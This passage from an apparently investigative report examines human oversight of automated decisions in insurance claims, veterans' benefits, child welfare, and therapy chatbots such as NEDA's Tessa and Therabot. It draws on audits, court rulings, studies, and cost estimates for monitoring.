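Much of this defence is reasonable, since a list of codes can approve routine payments well without a doctor. But the 94 percent are the claims that software paid, and the doctors' review matters only for the other 6 percent. If the 300,000 denials were 6 percent of the total, PxDx handled about five million claims in those two months, so even a low refusal rate affected many people. The number of wrong refusals is unknown, and complaints would not reveal it because Cigna expected only 5 percent of people to appeal.

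Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. Their insurance plans required a medical director to decide whether care was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that PxDx met this requirement because its doctors approved or denied the claims. *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), from the US District Court for the Eastern District of California, rejected that argument. The judge wrote that letting an algorithm decide as long as a medical director "pushes the button" conflicted with the plain language of the plans. He added that doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on a request allegedly could not even oversee the algorithm.

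At this stage, the judge had to assume that most of what the patients alleged was true. He has not found that Cigna's doctors actually worked this way. On the evidence before him, three of the six patients had claims that never went through PxDx, so they could not challenge its use. *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reports that he also dismissed all six patients' claims for the unpaid benefits themselves, but let them try again. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) again denied that PxDx is an algorithm. In January 2026, *The High-Stakes Healthcare AI Battles To Watch In 2026* (Albarazi, 2026) still listed the case among the year's main disputes.

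### The fastest reviewer in Philadelphia

Reviewers can rush even when no software is involved. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) considers final approval of a disability claim the last safeguard against mistakes. At its Philadelphia benefits office, one senior employee gave this approval to about 85,300 claims between 2022 and 2024, some 19 times the national average for the job. The employee spent 4.7 minutes on each claim, compared with about 21 minutes for colleagues elsewhere, according to the VA Office of Inspector General's *Inadequate Oversight Allowed a Senior Benefits Representative to Inaccurately Authorize Thousands* (2025).

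The department's internal watchdog re-examined 32 of the roughly 15,600 decisions that the employee approved in the first half of 2024 and found at least one error in 27 of them, suggesting an error rate of about 84 percent. Some errors were only procedural, but others led to at least an estimated $2.2 million in wrong payments. The watchdog did not test a matching sample from slower reviewers, so we can't tell from its figures how many of these errors the employee would have caught with another 16 minutes. But it concluded that some probably occurred because the employee had not opened the necessary documents.

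Senior managers noticed the pace, and in October 2023 one district director called it a redflag, writing that it was unrealistic unless the person just approved everything. But this one employee supplied more than 35 percent of the claims that the Philadelphia office needed to meet its annual goal, and VA judged the office's director partly on that goal. The local manager set a limit of eight to ten approvals an hour, which still left only six to eight minutes for each, and nobody checked which documents the employee opened.

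The routine quality check didn't help either. It sampled three cases a month from an employee who was approving about 2,400, and the employee met the quality standard every year.

### A human in the loop as a luxury

Some agencies now say they can't spare staff to review AI's work. In October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, told a conference that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because staff and contract cuts had left too few resources. He wanted AI tools to do the work and report back (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*).

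Rojas was talking about IT and security, not about SNAP. He proposed substitutes, which were to give AI agents (software that carries out tasks on its own) only the privileges they needed and to continuously monitor the department's networks and tools. Other officials disagreed with him, including Ajay Phogat, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, who spoke at the same event in favour of keeping humans in the loop.

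The substitutes make sense for security. An agent that can't open a database can't leak it, and monitoring can pick up unusual traffic. The substitutes would do much less in a benefit office, where a wrongful refusal looks like normal business because the software is allowed to read the record and send the letter. To find the mistake, someone has to know that the record is wrong.

### The dispute over veterans' claims

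VA has the same shortage, and mistakes in its disability claims cost people their income. It had about 600,000 claims pending in July 2026, 80 percent of them still in evidence gathering, according to FedScoop's *VA's AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from Congress*. At a House hearing on 13 July, Robert Orifici, a senior VA technology official, said a trained employee decides every disability claim and AI only supports the decision.

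Nikki Budzinski, the subcommittee's leading Democrat, replied that VA had lost 2,700 claims examiners since January 2025. She said VA's tools often produced incorrect information, which made examiners feel like unpaid software testers, and that VA punished those who missed production targets. Tom Barrett, the Republican chair, also wanted a human always involved in decisions. The two parties agreed on this but argued over whether enough people remained to do it.

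Orifici's statement was about disability claims. VA also pays benefits to the families of veterans who died because of their service, and software can handle these claims from start to finish. The software may grant a claim but not deny one, and it passes any claim it can't grant to staff. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) covered about 8,100 automated decisions from the year ending in August 2024.

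Nearly all the decisions or their letters had a legal or procedural fault, such as an incomplete summary of the evidence. The evidence still supported most of the grants, so the faults affected families less than their frequency suggests. Errors led to at least $2.7 million in improper payments, across at least 2 percent of cases. Software that can approve claims but never refuse them is fairly safe for claimants, although it can waste public money.

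VA still checked automated decisions less thoroughly than those its staff made. Its checklist for staff decisions covered whether the evidence was complete and the overall decision appropriate. The checklist for automated decisions mostly covered whether the software had read the data correctly and followed its own rules. VA agreed to revise the automated checklist but objected to any suggestion that the two should be identical.

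An older VA tool shows why automated assistance may not save a careful reviewer much time. From late 2021, the tool compiled blood pressure readings and medications from veterans' records into a summary sheet. The sheets left out some readings and got others wrong, according to the VA Office of Inspector General's *Improvements Needed for VBA’s Claims Automation Project* (2023). Staff were also instructed on each sheet to search all the evidence, so they could save much time only by skipping that search and relying on a faulty summary.

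The watchdog found that 16 of 60 decisions in the project were wrong, but it blamed the errors mainly on confusing guidance to staff. Although VA's own reviewers had scored the summary sheets as 100 percent accurate, a contractor later found faults in every sheet it examined. VA admitted that the local reviewers were experts in claims, not in automation. More reviewers of the same kind would not have filled that gap.

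Whether errors are rising now is less clear. Government Executive's *AI is helping VA speed up claims processing* (2026) reports that VA officials told lawmakers errors had not risen as AI use expanded, which Democrats disputed. The War Horse has reported that VA accuracy was about 94 percent for individual medical issues and 84 percent for whole claims. Both figures were the best in two years, though accuracy on individual issues was below the 98 percent target.

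The evidence on the other side is suggestive. Katz (2026) reports in *The VA’s Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to ‘Egregious’ Mistakes* that the number of pending "higher-level reviews", in which a more senior employee reconsiders a claim, has doubled since President Trump took office in January 2025. One veteran, Paul Rushing, received a refusal that cited medical problems he didn't have. He suspected that someone had copied them from another veteran's letter, a mistake as likely to come from a hurried person as from a computer. VA employees told Hogan (2026), in *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans’ claims soar*, that an automated tool makes mistakes that can delay or deny benefits.

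Pending reviews can double because of more decisions, slower reviewers, or more mistakes. Employees see individual errors but not the overall error rate. VA could settle much of the argument by having experienced examiners re-decide a random sample of claims, with and without the tool's output, and publishing the results.

The task may soon get harder. In *VA Disability Benefits*, Thomas (2026) testified that VA expects generative AI to help with a preliminary decision on claims. Thomas is chief scientist of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. He warned that errors in such systems could be difficult to detect because even their designers may not fully understand how they produce an answer. In 2021, GAO made ten recommendations for improving how VA trains claims processors. By July 2026 VA had carried out eight of them, but it had still not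 shown that it was evaluating the training.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Training matters more once software takes over the routine work, for reasons the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Writing about factories, power plants and aircraft, she observed that engineers automate a process because they think the human operator is unreliable, then leave that operator the tasks they could not automate. The operator must watch the machine and take over when it fails.

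Monitoring an automated system and taking over when it fails are both harder than they look. People are bad at watching for rare events, and Bainbridge cited research showing that attention drops after about half an hour even in people who are trying hard. Taking over requires skill, which fades without use. Even an experienced operator may be out of practice after years of monitoring, and the machine is likely to fail in unusual conditions.

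She also pointed out that the operators of her time could supervise automatic systems because they had once run the plant by hand, and that their successors would not have that experience. The better an automatic system works, the less practice people get and the more an organisation has to spend on training them, whereas savings plans usually assume that better automation will reduce training costs.

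Benefit agencies describe it as an advantage that automation leaves the hard cases to staff, as with Michigan's new unemployment system. Staff do get more time for those cases, if they keep their jobs. But a new caseworker learns what an ordinary payslip looks like from hundreds of easy claims, and someone who has seen only difficult ones has less to compare them with. An office may not notice this loss of practice for years, until the people who learned on easy claims retire.

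### What colonoscopies suggest about deskilling

The best-known recent evidence of deskilling comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on four centres in Poland that introduced AI at the end of 2021 to highlight possible growths on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel. Afterwards the centres used it for some examinations and not others, depending on the date.

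The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before and 22.4 percent of 648 patients after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience doesn't explain the drop.

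Lost skill is one possible explanation. A doctor who gets used to a highlighted box may search less actively when no box appears. But nobody randomly assigned doctors to work with or without AI, and the patients in the two periods may have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for. The number of colonoscopies in the study also rose from 795 before the tool was introduced to 1,382 afterwards, including those done with AI. If that reflects a heavier workload, tired or hurried doctors could have missed more growths even without losing any skill.

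Another figure from the study makes loss of skill a less convincing explanation. In the later period, doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, also below the earlier rate without AI. If only skill had changed, the tool should have made up for at least some of the loss, and perhaps it did. But something else may have lowered detection in both groups. Three months is also a short time for an expert to lose a skill, so a change in attention seems at least as likely.

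The study justifies concern about deskilling, and benefit agencies rarely make this sort of measurement. It does not show that caseworkers lose their judgement at the same speed, because finding a growth on a moving image is a different skill from noticing that an applicant's story doesn't match her payslip.

### Experiments on automation bias

Laboratory experiments can separate the software's influence from changes in patients or workload. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions supposedly from an AI, some of which were deliberately wrong.

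| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

The three groups did about equally well when the suggestion was correct, so an employer who tested them only on such cases would see no reason to pay for experience. Experience helped when the suggestion was wrong, but even the most experienced readers accepted the error or made a different one more than half the time. The experiment probably exaggerates how often this happens in a clinic, because real systems may be wrong less often and doctors have more information about real patients.

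In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) had 28 pathology experts estimate the share of tumour cells in images, first alone and then with AI advice. The advice improved their estimates overall, but in 7 percent of cases, bad advice led them to abandon a correct estimate.

Hurrying the experts did not make this happen more often, although it seemed to make the errors larger. So a longer review does not by itself prevent automation bias. But these experts had a limited time to judge an image and could not have learned much more by waiting. A benefits officer can use an extra ten minutes to phone an employer, and the experiment did not test that kind of review.

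### The screeners who overruled wrong scores

Some reviewers do catch the machine's mistakes. In 2016 Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, gave its child-welfare hotline staff a tool that scores each report of possible abuse or neglect from 1 to 20. The score estimates the risk that the county will later remove the child from home, and staff use it when deciding whether to send an investigator. For the highest scores, the county expected an investigation unless a supervisor approved an exception.

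For a time, a technical fault fed wrong data into the tool, so some of the scores it displayed were too high or too low. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later calculated the correct scores and compared them with the screeners' decisions. The screeners had paid attention to the tool, since their decisions moved closer to its scores after it was introduced. But they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overruling it required a supervisor's approval.

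This is stronger evidence than an opinion survey or a laboratory test because the errors were accidental and the decisions were real. However, the researchers compared the displayed score with a corrected score, not with what was happening to the child, and a correctly calculated score can still be a bad prediction. The screeners also followed some of the incorrect scores.

The screeners' working conditions probably explain much of the result. They had spoken to the person making the report and could search the county's records on the family, so they had evidence that did not come from the score. At Cigna, the doctors reportedly signed denials without opening the file, so they had nothing to compare with the software's answer. The screeners could also act on their doubts. For the highest scores they had to persuade a supervisor, but the supervisor could approve an override, which Australia's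 aged care delegates cannot do.

The screeners also had practice, because the tool was new and they had previously made these decisions without a score. Bainbridge would have expected such people to supervise a machine well. The study is much weaker evidence about screeners hired later, who have seen a score beside every family since their first day. The county could learn more about them by having new staff decide some reports before they see the score, which would also give them practice.

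## Therapy chatbots and the staff behind them

Allegheny County's screeners could compare a score with what a caller had just told them, but a therapy chatbot usually talks with its user alone. Staff can still oversee it by reading the conversations or taking over when a user needs a person, but organisations often turn to chatbots because they are short of staff.

### The end of a helpline

The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), the largest US charity in its field, ran a helpline for more than 20 years. Six paid employees and about 200 volunteers handled 69,718 requests for help in 2022, according to Gizmodo's *Eating Disorder Helpline to Replace Human Staff With AI Chatbot*. Many of the volunteers had recovered from eating disorders.

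On 27 March 2023 the staff formally notified NEDA that they had unionised. Four days later, managers told them on a call that their jobs would end in June. The board's chair spoke on the call of a "transition to Tessa", a chatbot, according to WHYY's *National Eating Disorders Association phases out human helpline, pivots to chatbot*. The workers accused NEDA of union busting and filed charges with the federal labour board. They said they had asked for adequate staffing and training, not more money.

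NEDA denied that the union had anything to do with it, and its other reasons had some merit. Contacts more than doubled during the pandemic, and many came from people who were suicidal or suffering abuse. One volunteer recalled a suicidal girl who said she was 11. Her parents had just told her they didn't believe in eating disorders. NEDA had set up the helpline to give information and referrals, and its volunteers had no crisis training. Managers said NEDA now had a legal duty to report risks such as child abuse, which increased its liability and insurance premiums. The helpline could not immediately answer 46 percent of first contacts, and some people waited 6 to 11 days for a response.

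This explains why the helpline couldn't go on as it was, but not why a chatbot should take its place. NEDA also gave conflicting accounts of whether the chatbot was a replacement. Its email to volunteers announced a "pivot" to a "fully automated resource, Tessa". In May a spokesperson told Gizmodo that Tessa was "NOT a replacement for the Helpline". In June the chief executive, Liz Thompson, said that people had confused two separate decisions, and that NEDA never meant to suggest Tessa could offer the same human connection. Managers may have made the decisions separately, but visitors to the website would still have found a chatbot in place of a person.

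### What Tessa had been tested for

Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist at Washington University in St. Louis, led the team that built Tessa with NEDA's funding. The team wanted to reach people with eating disorders who never get treatment. Tessa took users through a several-week course on body image, and every reply came from a script. In a small study, college students who used it became less worried about their weight and shape than a control group, and the difference was still there after six months.

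That is decent evidence for an online course but weak evidence for a helpline, where a caller may ask anything or be in danger. Fitzsimmons-Craft herself said that Tessa was not an open-ended tool for people who wanted a listening ear.

Her team had also published evidence of Tessa's limits. When the chatbot asked users to set a small healthy eating goal, one answered that their goal was not to eat, and the scripted reply congratulated them on their hard work. The researchers found such failures by studying what users wrote, and corrected some of them. An organisation that runs the same chatbot without anyone reading the conversations loses the process that was improving the script.

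### How the weight-loss advice got through

In 2022 Cass, the company that operated Tessa, upgraded its systems and added a generative AI feature for answering questions. Tessa could now produce replies no psychologist had written. Cass's founder, Michiel Rauws, said NEDA's contract covered the change, while Thompson said Cass never told NEDA about it, according to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice, raising fears about AI* (2023). In May 2023, NEDA's spokesperson was still assuring reporters that Tessa couldn't go off script.

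NEDA had been warned about Tessa in October 2022, when Monika Ostroff, who ran another eating disorders association, sent it screenshots in which the chatbot recommended fruit over "unhealthy" snacks. Cass removed the wording. Rauws said the wording came from the original script, but Fitzsimmons-Craft said her team had not written it. Early in 2023, according to Rauws, Cass corrected an answer from the generative feature after NEDA reported it. Thompson said she didn't know which incident he meant. The generative feature, which could produce more such answers, stayed on after both corrections.

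In late May 2023, Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had had an eating disorder since childhood, tried Tessa. It advised her to lose one to two pounds a week by eating 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day than she burned. It also suggested buying skin calipers to measure her body fat, according to CBS News' *Eating disorder helpline shuts down AI chatbot that gave bad advice*. Maxwell said NEDA officials first posted that her account was a lie, then deleted the post after she sent screenshots, Morris (2023) reports in *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot it planned to use*. NEDA took Tessa offline on 30 May, two days before the helpline's online chat was due to close. After reading Maxwell's conversation, Fitzsimmons-Craft concluded that the chatbot had been improvising, according to WMAR's *Chatbot intended to help people with eating disorders turns harmful*.

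Much of this advice would look normal in a diet leaflet, so a general reviewer could easily have approved it. The helpline's staff would probably have seen the danger. But they still had their jobs when Ostroff complained, and their work was to answer people, not to read Tessa's replies. Keeping them on would not have fixed the chatbot unless NEDA had also given some of them an hour or two a week to review its conversations. Outsiders who knew the illness went looking for faults and found the ones that became public.

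Faith Fischetti, a helpline volunteer, also tried Tessa and got links unrelated to her questions. She asked why NEDA couldn't keep both, with a chatbot to screen people at any hour and a person for those who needed one.

### The people inside the Therabot trial

The best-known trial of a generative therapy chatbot had far more human checking than Tessa did. *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau) covers 210 adults with depression or generalised anxiety, or at high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers, most of them at Dartmouth College, gave 106 participants a chatbot called Therabot and put the other 104 on a waiting list. They prompted the Therabot group to use it every day for four weeks, then let them use it as they liked for another four.

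People who used Therabot improved more than those on the waiting list, by roughly 0.85 to 0.9 standard deviations for depression, about 0.8 for anxiety and 0.6 to 0.8 for eating disorder symptoms. Researchers usually call 0.8 a large effect. After eight weeks, depression scores on a 27-point scale fell by 7.9 points with Therabot and by 4.2 on the waiting list, so around half of the improvement would probably have happened without Therabot.

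Participants trusted Therabot about as much as people trust a mental health professional, according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025). No group in the trial saw a therapist, though, so the trial can't show whether Therabot works as well as one.

Nicholas Jacobson, who led the research, personally monitored all the messages for problematic replies, according to MedPath's *First clinical trial shows AI therapy bot effective for depression and anxiety*. Staff contacted participants 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct something Therabot had written, such as medical advice. The effective treatment was therefore a chatbot plus a team of researchers who read every message and could contact participants.

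Most of the average benefit would probably remain without that team. Even if each of the 28 contacts involved a different person, staff never had to step in for 78 of the 106 participants, and it's hard to see how they could have produced such a large effect in people they didn't contact. Some participants may have taken the programme more seriously because they knew researchers were involved, but that is true of most trials.

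A trial this small could easily miss rare, serious harm, even if no staff had been monitoring participants. If nobody in a group of 106 comes to serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 percent, by a common rule of thumb (three divided by the number of people). In a service with 100,000 users, that would be about 3,000 people. Staff also stepped in during this trial, so it gives no direct evidence about what would have happened to the people they contacted if they hadn't.

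Michael Heinz, the study's first author, said that no generative AI agent was ready to work fully autonomously in mental health care. Jacobson said the trial did not validate commercial therapy apps, and he thought most of them had no trained researchers watching the conversations. Both spoke in 2025, and newer models may well make fewer mistakes than Therabot did. Staff would then have fewer responses to correct, but some users would still be suicidal.

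### What monitoring would cost

Suppose a service wants staff to read every message. It has 1,000 active users, who each receive 100 replies a month. A reviewer is paid $50 an hour and takes 15 seconds to read a reply and the message before it. Suppose also that one reply in 1,000 is harmful, or 100 a month.

The service could also have software flag suspicious replies. Say it flags 1 percent of them, including 80 of the 100 harmful ones, and a reviewer spends three minutes on each because they have to read back through the conversation. (All these figures are invented.)

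| What the reviewers read | Hours a month | Monthly cost per 1,000 users | Harmful replies seen, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every reply | 417 | $20,800 | 100 |
| A random 5 percent | 21 | $1,000 | 5 |
| Flagged replies | 50 | $2,500 | 80 |
| Flagged replies and a random 5 percent of the rest | 71 | $3,500 | 81 |

The random sample is how staff learn that the flags miss harmful replies. Software set to look for suicidal language, for example, would have kept missing Tessa's advice about calories. But adding the sample to the flags costs $1,000 a month and turns up only one more harmful reply, so a manager looking for savings would cut it.

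The last column assumes that reviewers recognise every harmful reply they read, which is generous given how quickly attention fades.

Someone also has to act on what the reviewers find. In the Therabot trial, which had 106 users, staff contacted users 28 times in eight weeks, or about 130 times a month per 1,000 users. At half an hour each, that adds about $3,300 a month. Including follow-up, monitoring costs around $7 per user per month if staff read only flags and a sample, and about $24 if they read everything. A weekly hour with a therapist on the same pay would cost over $200 a month, so even a fully monitored chatbot costs about an eighth as much.

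Faster review costs more, but a review the next afternoon is too late for a user who writes at two in the morning that they have taken an overdose. Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes 730 hours a month, which costs $36,500 at $50 an hour. If one person can handle all the alerts, that comes to $36.50 a month per user for a service with 1,000 users, but only about 37 cents for one with 100,000. A large company could therefore afford round-the-clock staff much more easily than a charity like NEDA, which might do better to pass emergencies to an existing crisis line.

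### A chatbot that gathers facts for clinicians

A service can also keep its clinicians and use a chatbot to prepare their work. Rogers Behavioral Health, which provides mental health and addiction treatment in ten US states, announced a partnership with the company Limbic in late 2024. By August 2025, Rogers was using Limbic's intake chatbot and a voice agent to collect information from new patients. *Mental health workers say algorithmic triage is hurting patients* (Romeo, 2026) quotes a Rogers spokesperson who said that the technology gives staff more time for patients and that only licensed clinicians decide on admission and treatment.

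Some employees told Romeo that patients were ending up in the wrong programmes. Erin Quinlan, a behavioural specialist in Madison, Wisconsin, described a patient at very high risk of suicide who needed a hospital bed but went into the lowest level of care in her building. She estimated that each of her group classes, usually of eight or more people, included at least one person who shouldn't have been there. A former therapist said screening for past aggression seemed to have declined.

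Both sides could be right, because a clinician who makes every decision can still make a bad one if the intake didn't include a question about suicide attempts. But there is no earlier figure to compare with Quinlan's estimate, and clinicians sent patients to the wrong care before chatbots existed. The workers also voted 54 to 4 in April 2026 to join a union that campaigns on AI, and that union helps fund Capital & Main, which published the article. Limbic's case study, which describes the project as a success, has the opposite bias.

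### Kaiser's triage

That union, the National Union of Healthcare Workers (NUHW), has a much larger dispute with Kaiser Permanente, an insurer and health care provider with 4.6 million patients in Northern California. The dispute is mainly about triage, the first assessment of what kind of help someone needs and how urgently they need it.

According to a complaint to regulators by NUHW (2026), until late 2023 a licensed therapist with special training assessed people by telephone, usually in 10 to 15 minutes. The therapist asked about the person's history and any risk of self-harm, listened to their tone and pace of speech, and could send them to an emergency room or book an appointment within 48 hours.

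The union says two systems have largely replaced those calls. In one, clerical staff ask scripted questions in calls that typically last less than three minutes, according to an earlier complaint (NUHW, 2025). In the other, called an e-visit, people with anxiety or depression fill in an online questionnaire, and the website takes seconds to recommend care.

The questionnaire takes seven questions from a standard anxiety test and eight of the nine questions from a depression test called the PHQ-9, leaving out the one about thoughts of death or self-harm. Kaiser's opening page tells people with thoughts of harming themselves to call their local clinic instead, which makes the omission less reckless. But this relies on a depressed person to read the instruction, recognise that it applies to them and make the call, whereas a triage clinician would have asked them about such thoughts.

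NUHW gathered the results of four e-visits between April and June 2026, each with a different level of symptoms:

| Depression score (out of 24) | Anxiety score (out of 21) | What the website offered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Stress support, self-care apps, classes, or the option of contacting a clinic |
| 7 | 7 | Virtual therapy with Meru Health |
| 14 | 13 | Virtual therapy with Meru Health |
| 24 | 21 | Virtual therapy with Two Chairs, or therapy with Kaiser |

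Meru Health is a 12-week programme of videos and exercises that includes up to four video sessions with a therapist. The scores in the last row are the highest possible, meaning the person gave the worst answer to every question. The website still offered only a link for booking an appointment, with no indication of how soon it would be.

The union's four tests, run during a contract dispute, show that the recommendations arrive before any clinician could have read the answers. Four tests are too few to show how often the tool sends people to the wrong place. A clinician might still read the answers afterwards. Kaiser said in a 2025 blog post that a health care professional reviews e-visit answers and that patients get a response within four hours, according to CalMatters' *Kaiser used an algorithm — not clinicians — to triage mental health patients* (2026). Union members say they have seen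 no sign of such a review for mental health.

Kaiser disputes the union's description. It told CalMatters that the e-visit does not use AI to diagnose patients or make clinical decisions, and that licensed professionals still make those decisions. In a statement reported in KQED's *‘Unacceptable’: San Francisco Officials Question Kaiser’s Approach to AI in Mental Health*, Kaiser called the tool an additional path to care and said every screen shows a phone number to reach a live person. It also said that clerical staff know how to pass emergencies to clinicians, and that it has spent more than $2 billion since 2020 to expand mental health care and now consistently meets the state's limits on wait times.

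Whether the tool counts as AI matters for the law but much less for the patient, because a fixed scoring rule can send someone to the wrong service just as a trained model can. In February 2026 Kaiser agreed to a $31 million federal settlement, most of it to repay patients who had gone elsewhere for mental health care. The US Department of Labor said Kaiser had used questionnaire answers to improperly keep patients from getting care. Kaiser says AI played no part in that case.

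### Staff cuts and the contract dispute at Kaiser

At Kaiser's centre in Walnut Creek, the triage team has shrunk from nine clinicians to three in just over three years, according to Harimandir Khalsa, one of the three. She told Romeo that she had seen the new system miss self-harm or an earlier suicide attempt. On a typical day, she said, as many as a third of her calls are with people who have struggled to get the right care. Ilana Marcucci-Morris, a therapist in Oakland, said patients who reach her after about two weeks are now more seriously ill than before.

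These are first-hand reports from people trained to recognise a missed case. But therapists mostly meet the patients the system failed or delayed. Someone with mild anxiety who filled in the questionnaire at midnight, liked the app and got better would never speak to Khalsa. Clinicians can therefore show that the new triage misses dangerous cases, but not that it misses more than the old one did.

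In 2025 Kaiser signed a union contract in Southern California saying that new technology, including AI, is intended "not to replace but to assist" therapists. It has refused the same wording in Northern California. When union negotiators asked whether the refusal meant layoffs, managers said they wanted "flexibility", according to NUHW's *2,400 Kaiser mental health therapists to strike on Wednesday, March 18* (2026).

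About 2,400 mental health workers held a one-day strike that month, and more than 23,000 nurses joined them. Kaiser said the union's claim was false and that AI would not replace human assessment or make care decisions, according to AP's *2,400 Kaiser mental health professionals strike in Northern California over AI concerns*.

Kaiser offered a joint committee on AI instead of the sentence, modelled on an earlier agreement with a different group of its unions. *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI* (Kochan, Kelly and Minster, 2026) examines that agreement, and Kaiser quotes MIT's Sloan School of Management, which published the report, as calling the agreement a "landmark". Kaiser Permanente (2026) told staff in June that NUHW had fully rejected the offer. In August, as the two sides entered mediation, Sims and Smith told staff in *NUHW bargaining next steps* (2026) that the committee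 was still on offer. San Francisco's Board of Supervisors has since passed a resolution urging Kaiser to limit its use of AI in mental health care (Gokhale, 2026, *San Francisco supervisors call on Kaiser to limit use of AI*).

Both proposals would leave a large gap. The committee would help inform recommendations, so managers could presumably ignore it. The union's sentence states an intention but sets no minimum number of staff. Kaiser could honour it and still let a triage team of nine shrink to three by not replacing people who leave.

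### When the alternative is no care

The best argument for therapy chatbots is that most people who might use one aren't choosing between it and a therapist. Only about 20 percent of people with eating disorders get formal treatment, according to Fitzsimmons-Craft, and Kaiser acknowledged in a settlement with the state that it lacked enough mental health providers. For a person who would otherwise get nothing, a chatbot that helps on average but sometimes makes mistakes may be a great improvement, and each year spent perfecting it is another year without care. The Therabot trial directly supports this argument, because it compared the chatbot with a waiting list, which is close to no care. Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) quotes the trial's researchers warning that companion chatbots, which some people already turn to, haven't been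 trained or tested to treat clinical-level symptoms. A chatbot built for therapy could be much safer.

It would be a mistake to apply this argument to everyone, though.

The argument that a chatbot is better than nothing holds only where the chatbot adds to what people had before. NEDA's users had a helpline, though it was slow and overstretched, and Kaiser's patients had a conversation with a licensed therapist. For them, the software can be fairly compared only with the service it displaced. An employer that cuts its staff can also create the shortage that later makes a chatbot look better than nothing.

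The case for digital triage is stronger where human triage was inconsistent. Rush, writing for the medical publisher JMIR, notes that these tools can make decisions more standardised and transparent but can also amplify bias. Rush favours combining them with human expertise.

A shortage of therapists is a weak reason to skip monitoring. On the invented figures above, a full-time therapist working 125 hours a month costs about $6,250 and can see fewer than 30 people a week. The same money would pay for reviewing flagged conversations and a sample of others, and for follow-up, for about 900 chatbot users. People with no other care also need monitoring most. A patient who uses an app between appointments has a therapist who may notice if they get worse, while someone who has only the chatbot depends on whoever reviews the conversations.

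## When appeals and courts become the main check

Once staff stop catching errors during casework, the people harmed have to find and contest the errors themselves, often while ill or short of money.

Many recipients never notice that anything is wrong. Between 2004 and 2020, Australia's Centrelink assigned some earnings to the wrong payment period, which could make a fortnight's benefit slightly too high or too low. *Australian Social Services Scandals*, by the law professor Terry Carney (2026), describes the mistake as unintentional and undetected. To spot it, a recipient would have needed to know the rules for splitting one pay packet between two benefit periods. Carney also describes a fault in the system that penalises jobseekers, which put about 310,000 people at risk of losing their payments because it started a 28-day deadline from the wrong date. Recipients could not have told from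 the letter alone that the deadline was wrong.

### The arithmetic of appeals

American health insurance has unusually good data on appeals. Medicare Advantage plans, private plans that provide Medicare, the federal insurance for older people, often require approval before treatment. In 2024 they refused 4.1 million requests in full or in part, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research group KFF. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 percent of these refusals, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7 percent of those appealed.

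That makes about 470,000 appeals and 380,000 reversals. The other 3.6 million refusals stood because nobody appealed them. The number of errors left uncorrected depends on how often those refusals were wrong, which we can't tell from appeals. The table uses several possible error rates and counts every reversal as a corrected error.

| Unappealed refusals that were wrong (assumed) | Wrong refusals that stood | Share of all errors |
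|---|---|---|
| 80.7%, the same as for appeals | 2.9 million | 89% |
| 40% | 1.5 million | 79% |
| 10% | 360,000 | 49% |
| 5% | 180,000 | 32% |

If more than about one in ten unappealed refusals is wrong, most errors go uncorrected. The first row is probably much too pessimistic because, as in Michigan, people who appeal are not a random sample. A doctor's office is more likely to appeal when the treatment is expensive and the case is strong. KFF also points out that some reversals happen because the first request lacked a document, so the insurer may have been right to refuse it at the time.

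A random sample avoids this problem. The US health department's inspector general had experts re-examine 250 refusals that 15 large insurers made in 2019, according to APTA (2022), the physical therapists' association. Thirteen percent of the refused requests met Medicare's rules and should have been approved, according to AHA (2022), the hospitals' association. In the same year, patients appealed 7.5 percent of refusals and won more than 80 percent of those appeals, so appeals reversed roughly 6 percent of all refusals. Even if every reversal fixed a real error, about half of the errors remained. The sample is small, so the true share of wrongful refusals could be noticeably higher or lower than 13 percent, but still far below the 80 percent success rate of appeals.

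The success rate also depends on the stage of the appeal. If a Medicare Advantage plan upholds its own refusal, the case goes automatically to an outside reviewer, which gives the plan a reason to concede strong cases first. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) found that large plans reversed 67 percent of appealed refusals in 2025, compared with 43 percent in marketplace plans, which have no automatic outside review. The outside reviewers overturned only 3 percent of the refusals they saw in 2022, according to the Commonwealth Fund. Neither the 3 percent nor the 80 percent proves how accurate an insurer's refusals are.

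### The lawsuit over nH Predict

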